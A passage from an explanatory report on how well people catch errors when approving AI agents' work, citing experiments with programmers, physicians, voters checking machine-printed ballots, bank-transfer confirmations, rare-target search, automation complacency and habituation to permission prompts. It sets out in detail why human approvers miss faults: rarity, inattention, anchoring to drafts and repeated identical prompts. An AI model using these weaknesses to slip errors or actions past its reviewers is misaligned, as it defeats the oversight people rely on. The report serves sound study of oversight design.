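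Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. They also spent longer on the successful attempts, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. Because a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether she caught the errors, an employer would learn somewhat more by asking what she checked.

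#### After a visible failure

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts (50%) when it came in the next task, but in one of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between.

This is the most striking result in the study but also one of the least secure. Each participant had the same order of conditions in both rounds, so the 50% comes from twelve people and the 9% from six others. Six people could easily include a few weak programmers, and the two groups didn't face the same mix of tasks. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for task difficulty. But when Dissanayake and colleagues combined the two groups and compared them with participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure, the success rates were nearly identical, at close to 40%. They call the short-lived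 effect suggestive, which seems right.

There is better evidence that people improve once they learn they have missed something. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw their results. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they recognised far more of the defects. One participant said an unexpected failure in the first round had made them suspect a trap. Practice probably explains some of the improvement too. In ordinary work, reviewers get such feedback only when somebody discovers the error later.

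### Why the rates differ

*HANSEL* (2026), an experiment with web agents, is a useful comparison because checking was the participants' only job. Each of the 14 people verified eight answers, half of them wrong, and had up to five minutes per answer. With an ordinary display of the answer, its sources and the agent's steps, they corrected 17 of 28 wrong answers, or 61%.

| Who checked what | Faulty items per person | Faults caught |
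|---|---|---|
| 1,053 testers, commands | 1 per session, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts | 13.6% |
| 20 physicians, drafted replies | 4 of 18 | about 33% |
| 36 programmers, code with silent defects | 2 of 6, plus 2 with visible failures | 39% |
| 34 people from outside the software industry, everyday actions | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| 14 people, a web agent's answers | 4 of 8 | 61% |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. For the programmers, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 51%, and it should be wider because most of the attempts came in pairs from the same person. The physicians' rate falls inside that range, so we can't conclude that programmers are better than physicians at catching errors. The testers' rate is clearly lower than the rest, even allowing for chance.

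The difficulty of the error can't explain why the testers did worst. If difficulty were the main cause, they should have done best, because their command was on the screen and, by Anthropic's description, clearly dangerous. The programmers had to work out what to test before they could see anything wrong.

Difficulty does help explain differences within the studies, as the two programming tasks show. Missing information is probably harder to catch than wrong information, because reviewers have to think of it unprompted. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, makes this point about AI-written medical notes. It also cites a result where human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so people can remove most errors from a machine's draft under some conditions. A misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical,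 which can alert the reader to the error. Newer tools that summarise consultations make a different kind of mistake. *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, by Biro and Ratwani, describes a test in which two such tools produced 44 draft notes with 127 errors. Omissions were the most common type.

People with more expertise catch more errors, but they still miss many. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The physicians were all qualified to spot the errors in their drafts, and any of them would presumably have recognised ketoacidosis in an exam question, but most missed it in a prewritten reply. Anthropic describes its testers as professionals but gives no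 details of their programming experience, so lack of knowledge may partly explain their low score.

Stakes don't easily explain these results, because no participant in any of these experiments could do real harm. One of the programmers said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more on a serious one. Real consequences might raise all five rates. Consistent with this, the reviews of live clinics found that clinicians answering real patients edited nearly everything they used, but they were also free to ignore the drafts.

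What people thought their job was may better explain the differences in detection rates. The testers had coding work to finish, and each prompt interrupted it. The physicians and programmers had to review the AI's work but also had to finish a reply or a program. Participants in the *HANSEL* experiment only had to verify answers, and Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant. The detection rates follow roughly the same order.

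Catch rates also rise with the share of faulty items, which is lowest for the testers and highest for the people verifying answers. Someone who has already found two uninvited purchases will look for a third, while someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has no reason to expect the next one to be different. The five experiments differ in too many other ways to separate this effect from that of the task. One comparison within Yan's experiment suggests that once faults are common, making them a larger share of the prompts doesn't help. In another group, an AI model approved eight of the required actions, so seven of the ten remaining prompts were for unrequested actions. The 44 participants in this group blocked 54% of those seven, no better than the 60% in the group that saw all 18 prompts.

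In ordinary use, errors are probably rare, and most people who approve an agent's actions are busy with something else. In both respects, their situation is closer to that of the testers than to that of the participants who caught 60%. An office manager whose agent has placed forty correct hinge orders might still do better than the testers, since the money is her firm's and she knows what hinges cost. But the higher rates come from people who encountered an error every few minutes, and none of the five experiments used errors that an attacker had disguised.

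## Do people miss errors because they cannot see them or because they do not look?

The office manager who approves an order for 4,000 hinges may never have looked at the quantity, or she may have looked and noticed nothing wrong. The mail log would be the same either way. If she didn't look, her employer has to get her to look. If she did, telling her to pay attention will do little, and she needs a clearer draft or something to compare it with.

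Most studies of AI agents can't show whether people were unable to see an error or didn't look. For example, nobody knows whether the physicians who edited a faulty draft and left the error in had read the faulty sentence. Researchers who study voting machines and bank transfers have come closer to separating the two causes, by watching people check or by changing how easy the error is to see.

### The ballot a machine prints

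A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen computer with a printer. The voter picks candidates on the screen, and the device prints a paper ballot showing her choices. She should read this ballot, which is the official record of her vote, before she feeds it into the scanner that counts it. The printed ballot is much like a prefilled action, and casting it is like the final click.

Security researchers worry that someone could hack the device so that it shows the right names on the screen but prints a wrong one. A recount wouldn't reveal the change, because the paper would be wrong and only the voter knows whom she chose.

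*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) tested whether voters would notice altered ballots at mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The 241 participants thought they were trying out a new type of voting machine. They voted in 13 contests from the city's most recent midterm election, and the machine changed one contest on every printed ballot. An observer noted whether each person looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

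Of the 91 participants who voted without special encouragement to check, about 40% looked at the printout, and only six (6.6%) told a poll worker that something was wrong.

Voters in real elections don't seem to look much harder. Richard DeMillo and two colleagues watched 87 people vote in a 2018 primary in Gatlinburg, Tennessee. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* reports that 47% of them cast the printed ballot without looking at it, and the others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, although it listed 18 contests. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that in a Georgia study of more than 4,000 voters on Election Day 2020, 20% didn't check their ballots at all, 31% looked for less than a second and 19% looked for more than five seconds.

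In a survey after the same election, 90% of respondents said they had double-checked their printed ballot, according to the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Confidence in the 2020-2021 Elections in Georgia* (2021). Some probably counted a glance as a check.

Voters have understandable reasons for not looking at their printed ballots. In interviews with 35 people who had tried both methods of voting, the Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* found that most trusted the printer to reproduce the screen, as a home printer would. The device had also asked them to review their choices before printing, so they thought they had finished checking. Fewer than half realised that the paper was the vote.

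### What reminders and lists achieve

Bernhard and colleagues tried six ways of getting the other 150 participants to check. In two of them, participants received a written list of candidates to vote for, which they could keep and compare with the printout.

| What the researchers did | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| Put a sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
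| Gave a spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| Said, after printing, that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Asked, after printing, whether the voter had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| Gave a list, and said that the paper is the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| Gave a list, and asked whether the voter had reviewed each selection | 21 | 95% | 86% |

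Neither the sign nor the early reminder measurably changed how many people reported the error. Eleven of the 30 people in the sign group never noticed the sign. Reminders from poll workers worked better when voters already had the printed ballot in their hands, though one voter replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

After printing, 25 people got a reminder that the paper was the official record. Twenty-three of them looked at it, but only four reported the error. Of the 91 people who got no reminder, 36 looked and six reported it. In both groups, about one in six of those who looked reported the error. The reminder got a much larger share of people to look, but they were no better at finding the error.

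Two seconds is a low threshold for counting someone as having looked, and many of these people probably just glanced at the page. Across the experiments with usable timings, participants who noticed the error took a median of 114 seconds between printing and casting their ballot, and the others took 32. Those who noticed may have spent some of the extra time talking to a poll worker.

The list made a much bigger difference, at least when combined with the question about each selection. Twenty of the 21 people in that group looked, and 18 (86%) reported the error. Only this method raised reporting by a statistically significant amount. The group was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate runs from about 64% to 97%.

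The list helped only if it matched the voter's choices. Eight of the 34 people who received a list voted differently from it in at least five places, and one of those eight noticed the altered contest. Of the 26 who followed the list, 73% noticed it.

Some people without a list could use a simple rule instead. One participant who had voted for Republicans throughout saw a Libertarian printed for governor and knew at once that it was wrong, without having to remember 13 names.

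### When people have to compare

Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, got a very different result. Their 64 participants followed a list to vote on a ballot of either 5 or 40 contests. The researchers told them beforehand to find any place where the printed ballot differed from how they had voted. Participants kept the list and circled the errors they found.

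Participants made four mistakes in 1,440 contests, an accuracy of 99.7%. This slightly overstates how well they did, because most contests were unaltered and someone who circled nothing would have scored about 84%. The detection rate is a more useful measure. There were 224 altered contests if the experimental groups were equal in size, which fits the total of 1,440. Participants missed three of these, so they caught almost 99%. The fourth mistake was a false alarm.

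They also took their time, averaging 57 seconds for the short ballot and 226 seconds, or almost six seconds per contest, for the long one. At the long-ballot pace, the voters in Gatlinburg would have needed about 100 seconds for their 18 contests.

These results don't contradict those from Ann Arbor. To catch an error, a person has to look and then notice it, so

*detection rate* = *share who look* × *share of those who notice*

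In an experiment with 108 people, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) measured separately how many examined the printout and how many of those found errors, and reported the results in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*. Only 25 people (23%) examined the printout, but 19 of those 25 (76%) found at least one error, so 17.6% of all participants detected one. Repeated instructions to check raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%.

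In Ann Arbor, without reminders, about 40% of participants looked at their ballots, and about 17% of those who looked noticed the error. A larger share looked than in the 2020 experiment, but a far smaller share of those who looked noticed the error. The most likely reason is that everyone in the 2020 experiment had a list. Some of them also had an easier task, because the machine had changed 40% of the contests on their ballots. When participants in Ann Arbor had a list and heard the right question, 90% of those who looked reported the error.

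So people can be excellent at this task, but participants in the 2022 experiment had a lot of help. They knew that the printout might be wrong, their only remaining job was to find errors, and they had the correct answers on a sheet of paper. An ordinary voter may have none of these advantages. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) found a similar effect when it tested a dishonest kiosk that issued credentials for online voting. Of the participants who first watched an instructional video, 47% reported the kiosk's misbehaviour, compared with only 10% of those who did not.

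### Whether elections can rely on voters

Kortum and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly motivation and procedure. They suggest publicity campaigns, better signs, and a separate table where voters can check their ballots without holding up the queue. They admit that the list almost certainly helped their participants, but note that most places allow voters to bring one.

Bernhard and colleagues also recommend lists and spoken reminders, but they doubt that these would protect a close election. Their argument depends on how few complaints an attack would produce. Suppose the reported margin of victory is a share *m* of all votes, and voters notice and correct a share *d* of the altered ballots. Switching one vote changes the margin by two, so the attacker needs altered ballots amounting to *m*/2 of all votes to go uncorrected. To achieve that, the attacker has to alter *m*/(2(1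 − *d*)) of all ballots. The share of voters who complain is then

*a* = *d* × *m* / (2(1 − *d*))

With a margin of 0.5% and a detection rate of 6.6%, fewer than one voter in 5,000 would complain. At the 86% detection rate from the best experiment, about one in 67 would.

Officials could easily overlook the smaller number, especially since voters tend to blame themselves. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) predicts that most people who find an error will say they made a mistake and ask for a fresh ballot. A few participants in Ann Arbor did suspect the error was their own, although the machine had changed every ballot. Bernhard and colleagues therefore consider hand-marked paper ballots the safest choice until someone shows that voters check machine-printed ballots well enough in real elections.

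The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither wants voters to be the only defence. Kortum and colleagues propose that officials test the machines during voting by casting scripted ballots and checking the printouts. Bernhard and colleagues think a clever attack could escape such tests. On the evidence so far, they are right to be cautious, because nobody has reproduced in a polling place the near-perfect checking seen in the laboratory.

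In elections, unlike in most approvals of an agent's work, a few alert voters can expose a faulty machine and so protect everyone else who uses it. If the office manager approves a payment to the wrong account, it doesn't help her that another customer of the same bank would have noticed.

### One wrong digit

Bank transfers are a better test of whether people can see an error when they look. Many banks have confirmed transfers by text message. The customer enters the account number and amount on the bank's website, and the bank texts back the details it received, with a code. She is supposed to compare those details with what she intended and enter the code only if they match. If malicious software on her computer has changed the account number, the text will show the changed number.

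AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, examined this method with a simulated bank. When the researchers had changed five or more digits, the transfer went through in 21% of cases, according to Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers*. When they had changed only one digit out of eight, it went through in 61%, as Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010), in *Display Security for Online Transactions*, report. (Their paper describes the larger change as half the digits.)

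Customers who don't look at the account number can't know how many digits are wrong, so roughly the same share should fail to look whether the change is small or large. That share can't be much more than 21%, because customers noticed the larger change in the other 79% of cases. Not looking therefore explains at most about a third of the failures with one wrong digit. In the remaining failures, which make up 40% of all cases with one wrong digit, the customer probably looked at the account number and still approved the wrong one.

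But people can look at a number without reading all of it. Suppose that 79% of customers compare four of the eight digits and the rest compare none. If five digits were wrong, any four would include at least one of them, so every customer who looked would catch the change. If only one digit were wrong, they would catch it half the time, for an overall detection rate of about 39%. The experiment found the same rate. This doesn't prove that people checked half the number, but it shows that a partial check can produce the same result as poor eyesight or lapses in attention.

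A small follow-up suggests that a written reference isn't enough for people to catch this kind of error. Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, gave ten students a printed sheet with five transfers to enter, then changed one digit of one account number. Seven of the ten approved the altered transfer when a simulated security device displayed the details, and four did when the device also read them aloud. Everyone used the silent version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also ran a larger online test but had to discard most of the responses, and many of the remaining participants had probably approved everything without reading it.

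The students had the correct numbers in front of them, just as participants in the 2022 ballot experiment had the correct names, but the names were much easier to compare. Two account numbers that differ in one digit look almost the same, unlike "Indiana Jones" and "Thomas Edison". The students also believed they were testing how easy the device was to use, and nobody had asked them to look for errors.

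Alzomai and colleagues conclude that software should do the comparing. They propose that the customer use a phone to photograph the transfer details on the computer screen. The phone would read the account number from the picture and compare it with the one in the bank's text message. In their trial, the phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 attempts, and they expected better cameras to raise that rate.

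This would catch a number that changed between the screen and the bank, but not one that was already wrong on the screen. That limit matters more when an agent fills in the form. The voter picked each name herself a minute earlier, and the bank customer typed the account number, but the office manager may never have seen the right number. If her agent copied it from a forged invoice, the invoice, the payment form and the bank's text message would all show the same wrong number. To catch the error, she or her software would have to compare the whole number with one from the firm's own supplier records.

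## Why do people stop checking an assistant that is usually right?

Suppose the office manager needs 30 seconds to compare a drafted hinge order with the previous one. At $60 an hour, the check costs $0.50. It pays if

*chance of an error* × *chance of catching it* × *loss if it goes through* > *cost of the check*

Suppose the agent gets one order in 500 wrong and she would catch 70% of those errors. If a wrong order costs $100, each check saves an average of 1/500 × 0.7 × $100, or $0.14, which is far less than the roughly $0.50 the check costs. If a wrong order costs $1,000, each check saves an average of $1.40, well above its cost. Checking is worthwhile when a wrong order costs more than about $357.

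A quick glance can be worthwhile even when a full check isn't. If a three-second glance costs $0.05 and catches 10% of the errors, it breaks even when a mistake would cost $250. For an order where a mistake would cost $300, it makes sense to glance at the draft and move on, as many people seem to do.

The person approving the orders doesn't know the agent's error rate. After 100 correct orders in a row she may feel sure of the agent, but the error rate could still be about 3%, by the 3/*n* rule for perfect scores. At that rate, checking a $100 order saves about $2.10, four times what the check costs. She can only know the 100 orders were correct if somebody checked them.

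### When somebody else bears the loss

The calculation changes if the reviewer bears only part of the loss. Suppose a mistake would cost the firm $1,000, but the manager expects to bear the equivalent of only a tenth of that, as a smaller bonus or an unpleasant meeting. The check is still worth $1.40 to the firm, but only $0.14 to her. The firm pays for her time, so checking doesn't cost her exactly $0.50, but she still has to put up with the tedium and the work that piles up meanwhile.

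In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2009) used this kind of reasoning to defend people who ignore security advice. Herley argued that advice does more harm than good unless the effort it takes is less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up, advice that prevents it entirely should take each user no more than about one second a day.

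Phishing was his main example. He put US losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Even at the minimum wage, three minutes a year spent studying web addresses would be worth more than phishing cost the average user. Banks also refunded most victims, so users themselves gained almost nothing by being careful.

Herley's argument is strong against advice that asks everyone to guard against a rare harm every day, but it applies less well to agents, whose errors may be much more common. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, while a manager who approves ten orders a day from an agent that errs once in 500 would face an error about every ten weeks. Herley also cites refunds, but these covered transfers the customer had not authorised, and a payment she approved herself does not clearly fit that description.

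Herley also showed why warnings about the worst case don't persuade people. If one order in 500 goes wrong, the worst case is 500 times as bad as the average, and the manager experiences the average. Herley thought users were right to go by the average. They are if the firm could absorb the error, but the average is a poor guide when an error would bankrupt the firm, because it can't make up the loss on the next 499 orders.

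### Rare errors are easier to miss

So far the chance of catching an error has stayed at 70%, however rarely the agent errs. Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, suggest that it would fall as errors became rarer. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers have since found the same effect with road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show it, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

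Researchers can rarely test targets as uncommon as a good agent's errors in a laboratory, because participants would need thousands of trials to see a few. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs avoided this problem by using about 200 million trials from a phone game in which players search simulated baggage X-rays. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The game's makers chose which items were rare, so some of the gap may exist because the rare items were harder to recognise.

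#### A higher bar or a wandering mind

One explanation is that people who expect to find nothing demand more evidence before they report a target. Psychologists call this threshold the criterion and distinguish it from sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", a very large effect, with no reliable change in sensitivity.

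The true shift is probably smaller. The more precise studies found smaller shifts, a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data to be included. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. People who approve an agent's actions seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them.

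Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. The 10% group missed a larger share of targets even though participants got no feedback, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

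The two explanations suggest different remedies. A manager who notices an order for 4,000 hinges but thinks it's "probably fine" needs too much evidence before she questions an order, and might need less if she knew how often the agent errs. Knowing the error rate wouldn't help if she simply wasn't paying attention. The pooled results and the single experiment don't establish how much each explanation contributes. Approving an order also differs from the tasks in those studies, because the manager has to compare the draft with something else.

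Higher stakes help, as you would expect if people weighed the effort of checking against its benefits, but they don't cancel the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger influence. Weighing effort against benefits therefore doesn't fully explain how hard people look.

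### When a better agent does more harm

If people look less carefully as errors become rarer, a more reliable agent will tend to have a less attentive reviewer. Whether more errors get through depends on which changes faster, because

*errors that get through* = *number of actions* × *error rate* × *share missed*

The search results can represent two pairs of agents. For the phone game, the table's last two rows use the 1% and 0.15% cut-offs as the actual rates, so they are only a rough illustration.

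| | Errors per 10,000 actions | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search, targets in 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| Laboratory search, targets in 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Phone game, items at 1% | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| Phone game, items at 0.15% | 15 | 73% | 11 |

In the first pair, errors became fifty times rarer and the share of them that people missed only quadrupled, so far fewer errors got through. In the second, errors became about seven times rarer but the share missed rose ninefold, so slightly more got through.

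The harm from reduced checking is limited, because a reviewer can't miss more than 100% of errors. If she now misses a share *m* of them, fewer errors will get through with a new agent whose error rate is less than *m* times the old one, even if she stops checking altogether. The physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts could approve every draft unread and still send fewer errors, provided that a new model made less than two thirds as many. For a reviewer who misses only 5%, the new agent would have to make less than a twentieth as many errors. Better agents are therefore most likely to increase harm where the reviewer used to catch most errors.

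A manager who follows the cost argument perfectly runs into the same problem. If each error costs $1,000 and a $0.50 check catches 70% of them, checking every order is worth the money until the agent errs less than once in 1,400 orders. When she stops checking at that point, the average loss from errors rises from $0.21 to $0.71 per order, even though the agent has become slightly better. Losses don't return to $0.21 until the agent errs only once in about 4,700 orders.

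If the firm bears the losses and pays for her time, it breaks even when she stops checking, because the extra $0.50 in losses equals what it saves on her time. If customers or patients bear the losses, they are worse off and someone else keeps the saving.

All this assumes that the errors stay equally costly and the agent's workload stays the same. But a firm that trusts its new agent may well give it three times as many orders, or larger ones.

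### Complacency

Engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of automated factories and power plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She thought effort couldn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. A common remedy was to require operators to keep a log, but she noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

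Bainbridge also pointed out that operators lose the knowledge they need for checking. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and an operator who only watches gets little practice. The office manager used to write the hinge orders herself, but a successor who has only ever approved them may not know that 4,000 hinges is an absurd quantity, however closely she reads the order.

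In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how people monitor automation while busy with other work. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

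After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. This suggests that people relax when a system is predictable, not only when it is good. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference, but people who approve an agent's actions usually have other work too.

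Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research that followed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. They found that this bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second approver doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught.

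It may be possible to reduce lapses in checking even if they can't be prevented. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more silent defects after seeing their results. But they had just learned that the agent made mistakes, whereas a reviewer who sees months of correct orders learns to expect none.

### The pull of the draft

A reviewer who pays attention can still be steered by what is already on the page. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) studied anchoring in replies to patients. They used GPT-4 to invent 100 cancer cases, each with a question from the patient. Six radiation oncologists first wrote their own replies, and later edited replies GPT-4 had drafted.

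Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the researchers worked, said the edited replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to what the doctors had written unaided. If left unedited, 7.1% of the drafts could have put the patient at risk and another 0.6% could have risked death, most often because they didn't tell the patient urgently enough to seek care.

Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* calls the similarity between the doctors' replies and the model's drafts pre-clinical evidence of anchoring, and raises the question of whether doctors will adopt the model's reasoning along with its words. That is possible, but the doctors may simply have found the drafts useful. The drafts contained more educational material than the doctors' own replies, and a busy doctor may keep a paragraph she wouldn't have had time to write. Similarity alone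 can't show whether the doctors deferred to the drafts or agreed with them.

The same ambiguity appears with real patients. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), an observational study at a non-English-speaking hospital, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, much more often than in the American clinics described earlier. Physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it, but they had chosen to use those drafts, presumably because they liked them.

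Anchoring would do the most harm where the draft leaves something out. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026) found that 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from small open models that had no special guidance. Of those drafts, 89% offered a medical assessment, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth, where the researchers work, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the drug might call for a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor editing the AI's draft could correct every sentence without thinking to ask about pregnancy.

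### What thorough editing costs

A reviewer has to rewrite a draft to undo its influence, which can take far longer than a 30-second check. According to Dartmouth, editing a draft may even take longer than writing a reply, but Seegmiller and colleagues didn't time anyone or watch anyone edit. They used nearly all of their 146,000 conversations to train models, and compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to several hundred other messages, some of which were partly synthetic.

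A second AI model searched the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. Sentences without a match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and leftover material in the draft counted as text she would have to delete. With the best commercial model, she could have kept about 20% of the draft, and the draft would have supplied about 43% of her reply. Combining the two measures, Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best drafts would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

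This estimate assumes that the clinician wants exactly the reply she would have written alone. The oncologists in Chen and colleagues' study evidently didn't insist on that. The estimate is therefore best read as what it would take to avoid the draft's influence completely, which few doctors are likely to do.

People often wouldn't need to check the assistant's work. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the estimated editing fell by only 24%, slightly less than with the best AI drafts. Competent clinicians answer the same message very differently, so most of these edits probably reflect preference rather than safety. A doctor loses little by accepting a sound reply that differs from her own, but she has to read it closely to know whether the difference affects safety.

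Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when the physician has to edit less than 30% of the content. The 2025 hospital study found that clinicians who used a draft spent less time writing but more time reading before they acted, so the total time was about the same. This is some evidence that they were checking the drafts, and if so, checking took up the time that the drafts saved.

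Newer models may shift that balance. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had produced them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.38, while those from two systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.46 and 1.41. These ratings are the clinicians' impressions and don't establish that the drafts were safe, because a clinician who missed an error would also give the draft a low rating.

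## What do consent dialogs and security warnings show about repeated approval?

Habituation may lead even a reviewer who has doubts about an agent to click through its prompts without noticing them. The office manager's hundredth Send prompt looks the same as the previous ninety-nine, whatever the email contains.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain habituation with a theory from the 1970s. The first time a person sees a warning, she forms a mental model of it. The next time, her brain automatically compares the warning with the model, and if they match, she relies on the model instead of looking closely. If this is right, attention should recover after a break, and it should fade more slowly if the warning's appearance keeps changing.

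### Measuring habituation

When people see the same image again, activity in the visual areas of the brain falls. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured this activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the accompanying changes in blood flow. They found that it dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and fell further after that.

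Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious the warnings were. Some of the software pictures were new each day, which let the researchers separate habituation from general tiredness. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per three-second viewing on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight.

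Half of the warnings were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance changed. They might gain a symbol or a red background, or jiggle or zoom as they appeared. For these warnings, the number of points people looked at fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly from day to day. The benefit was modest, and the figures don't measure what people decided.

The researchers' second experiment did measure decisions. They asked 102 students to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones for three working weeks, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Students first had to pass a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The researchers warned students in the instructions that they could lose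 their course credit if they reviewed too many apps with these permissions.

At the start, students refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose permission screen always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose screen kept changing its appearance refused 76%.

Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the early and late figures came from different people. Vance and colleagues followed the same people throughout, so their result is better evidence that repetition makes people less careful. Students may also have learned that breaking the rule did no harm, since the apps were safe. But both groups could have learned that, so it doesn't explain the 21-point gap between them. If chance played no part, the unchanging screen accounts for about two thirds of the 32-point fall, and the rest could be habituation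 or learning.

The students saw fewer than five permission screens a day. A coding agent can produce that many prompts in a few minutes.

### Habits from other dialogs

People can respond out of habit to a new dialog if it resembles ones they have seen before. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more likely users were to accept. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made them less likely to accept, although findings in social psychology had suggested the opposite.

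Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the online help to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. They concluded that people had become so used to compulsory licence agreements that they accepted anything similar without thinking. The voluntary wording may also simply have reminded people that they could refuse.

Earlier experiments that Vance and colleagues review suggest that changing the content isn't enough to break the habit. In one, people remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and did the same with new ones, even when the risk was different. In another, participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

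Some people approve permission requests without looking at them. In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installation, and users had to accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and watched 25 others install apps. In both studies, about 17% looked at the permissions. Of the 24 observed users whose attention the researchers could classify, ten didn't know the list existed. Another ten knew about it but didn't look, including three who said they used to.

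Most users wouldn't have understood the list anyway. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions allowed. Asked about a permission to "directly call phone numbers", 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, though the heading above it, "Services that cost you money", may have misled them. Still, a fifth of the people in the laboratory study could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

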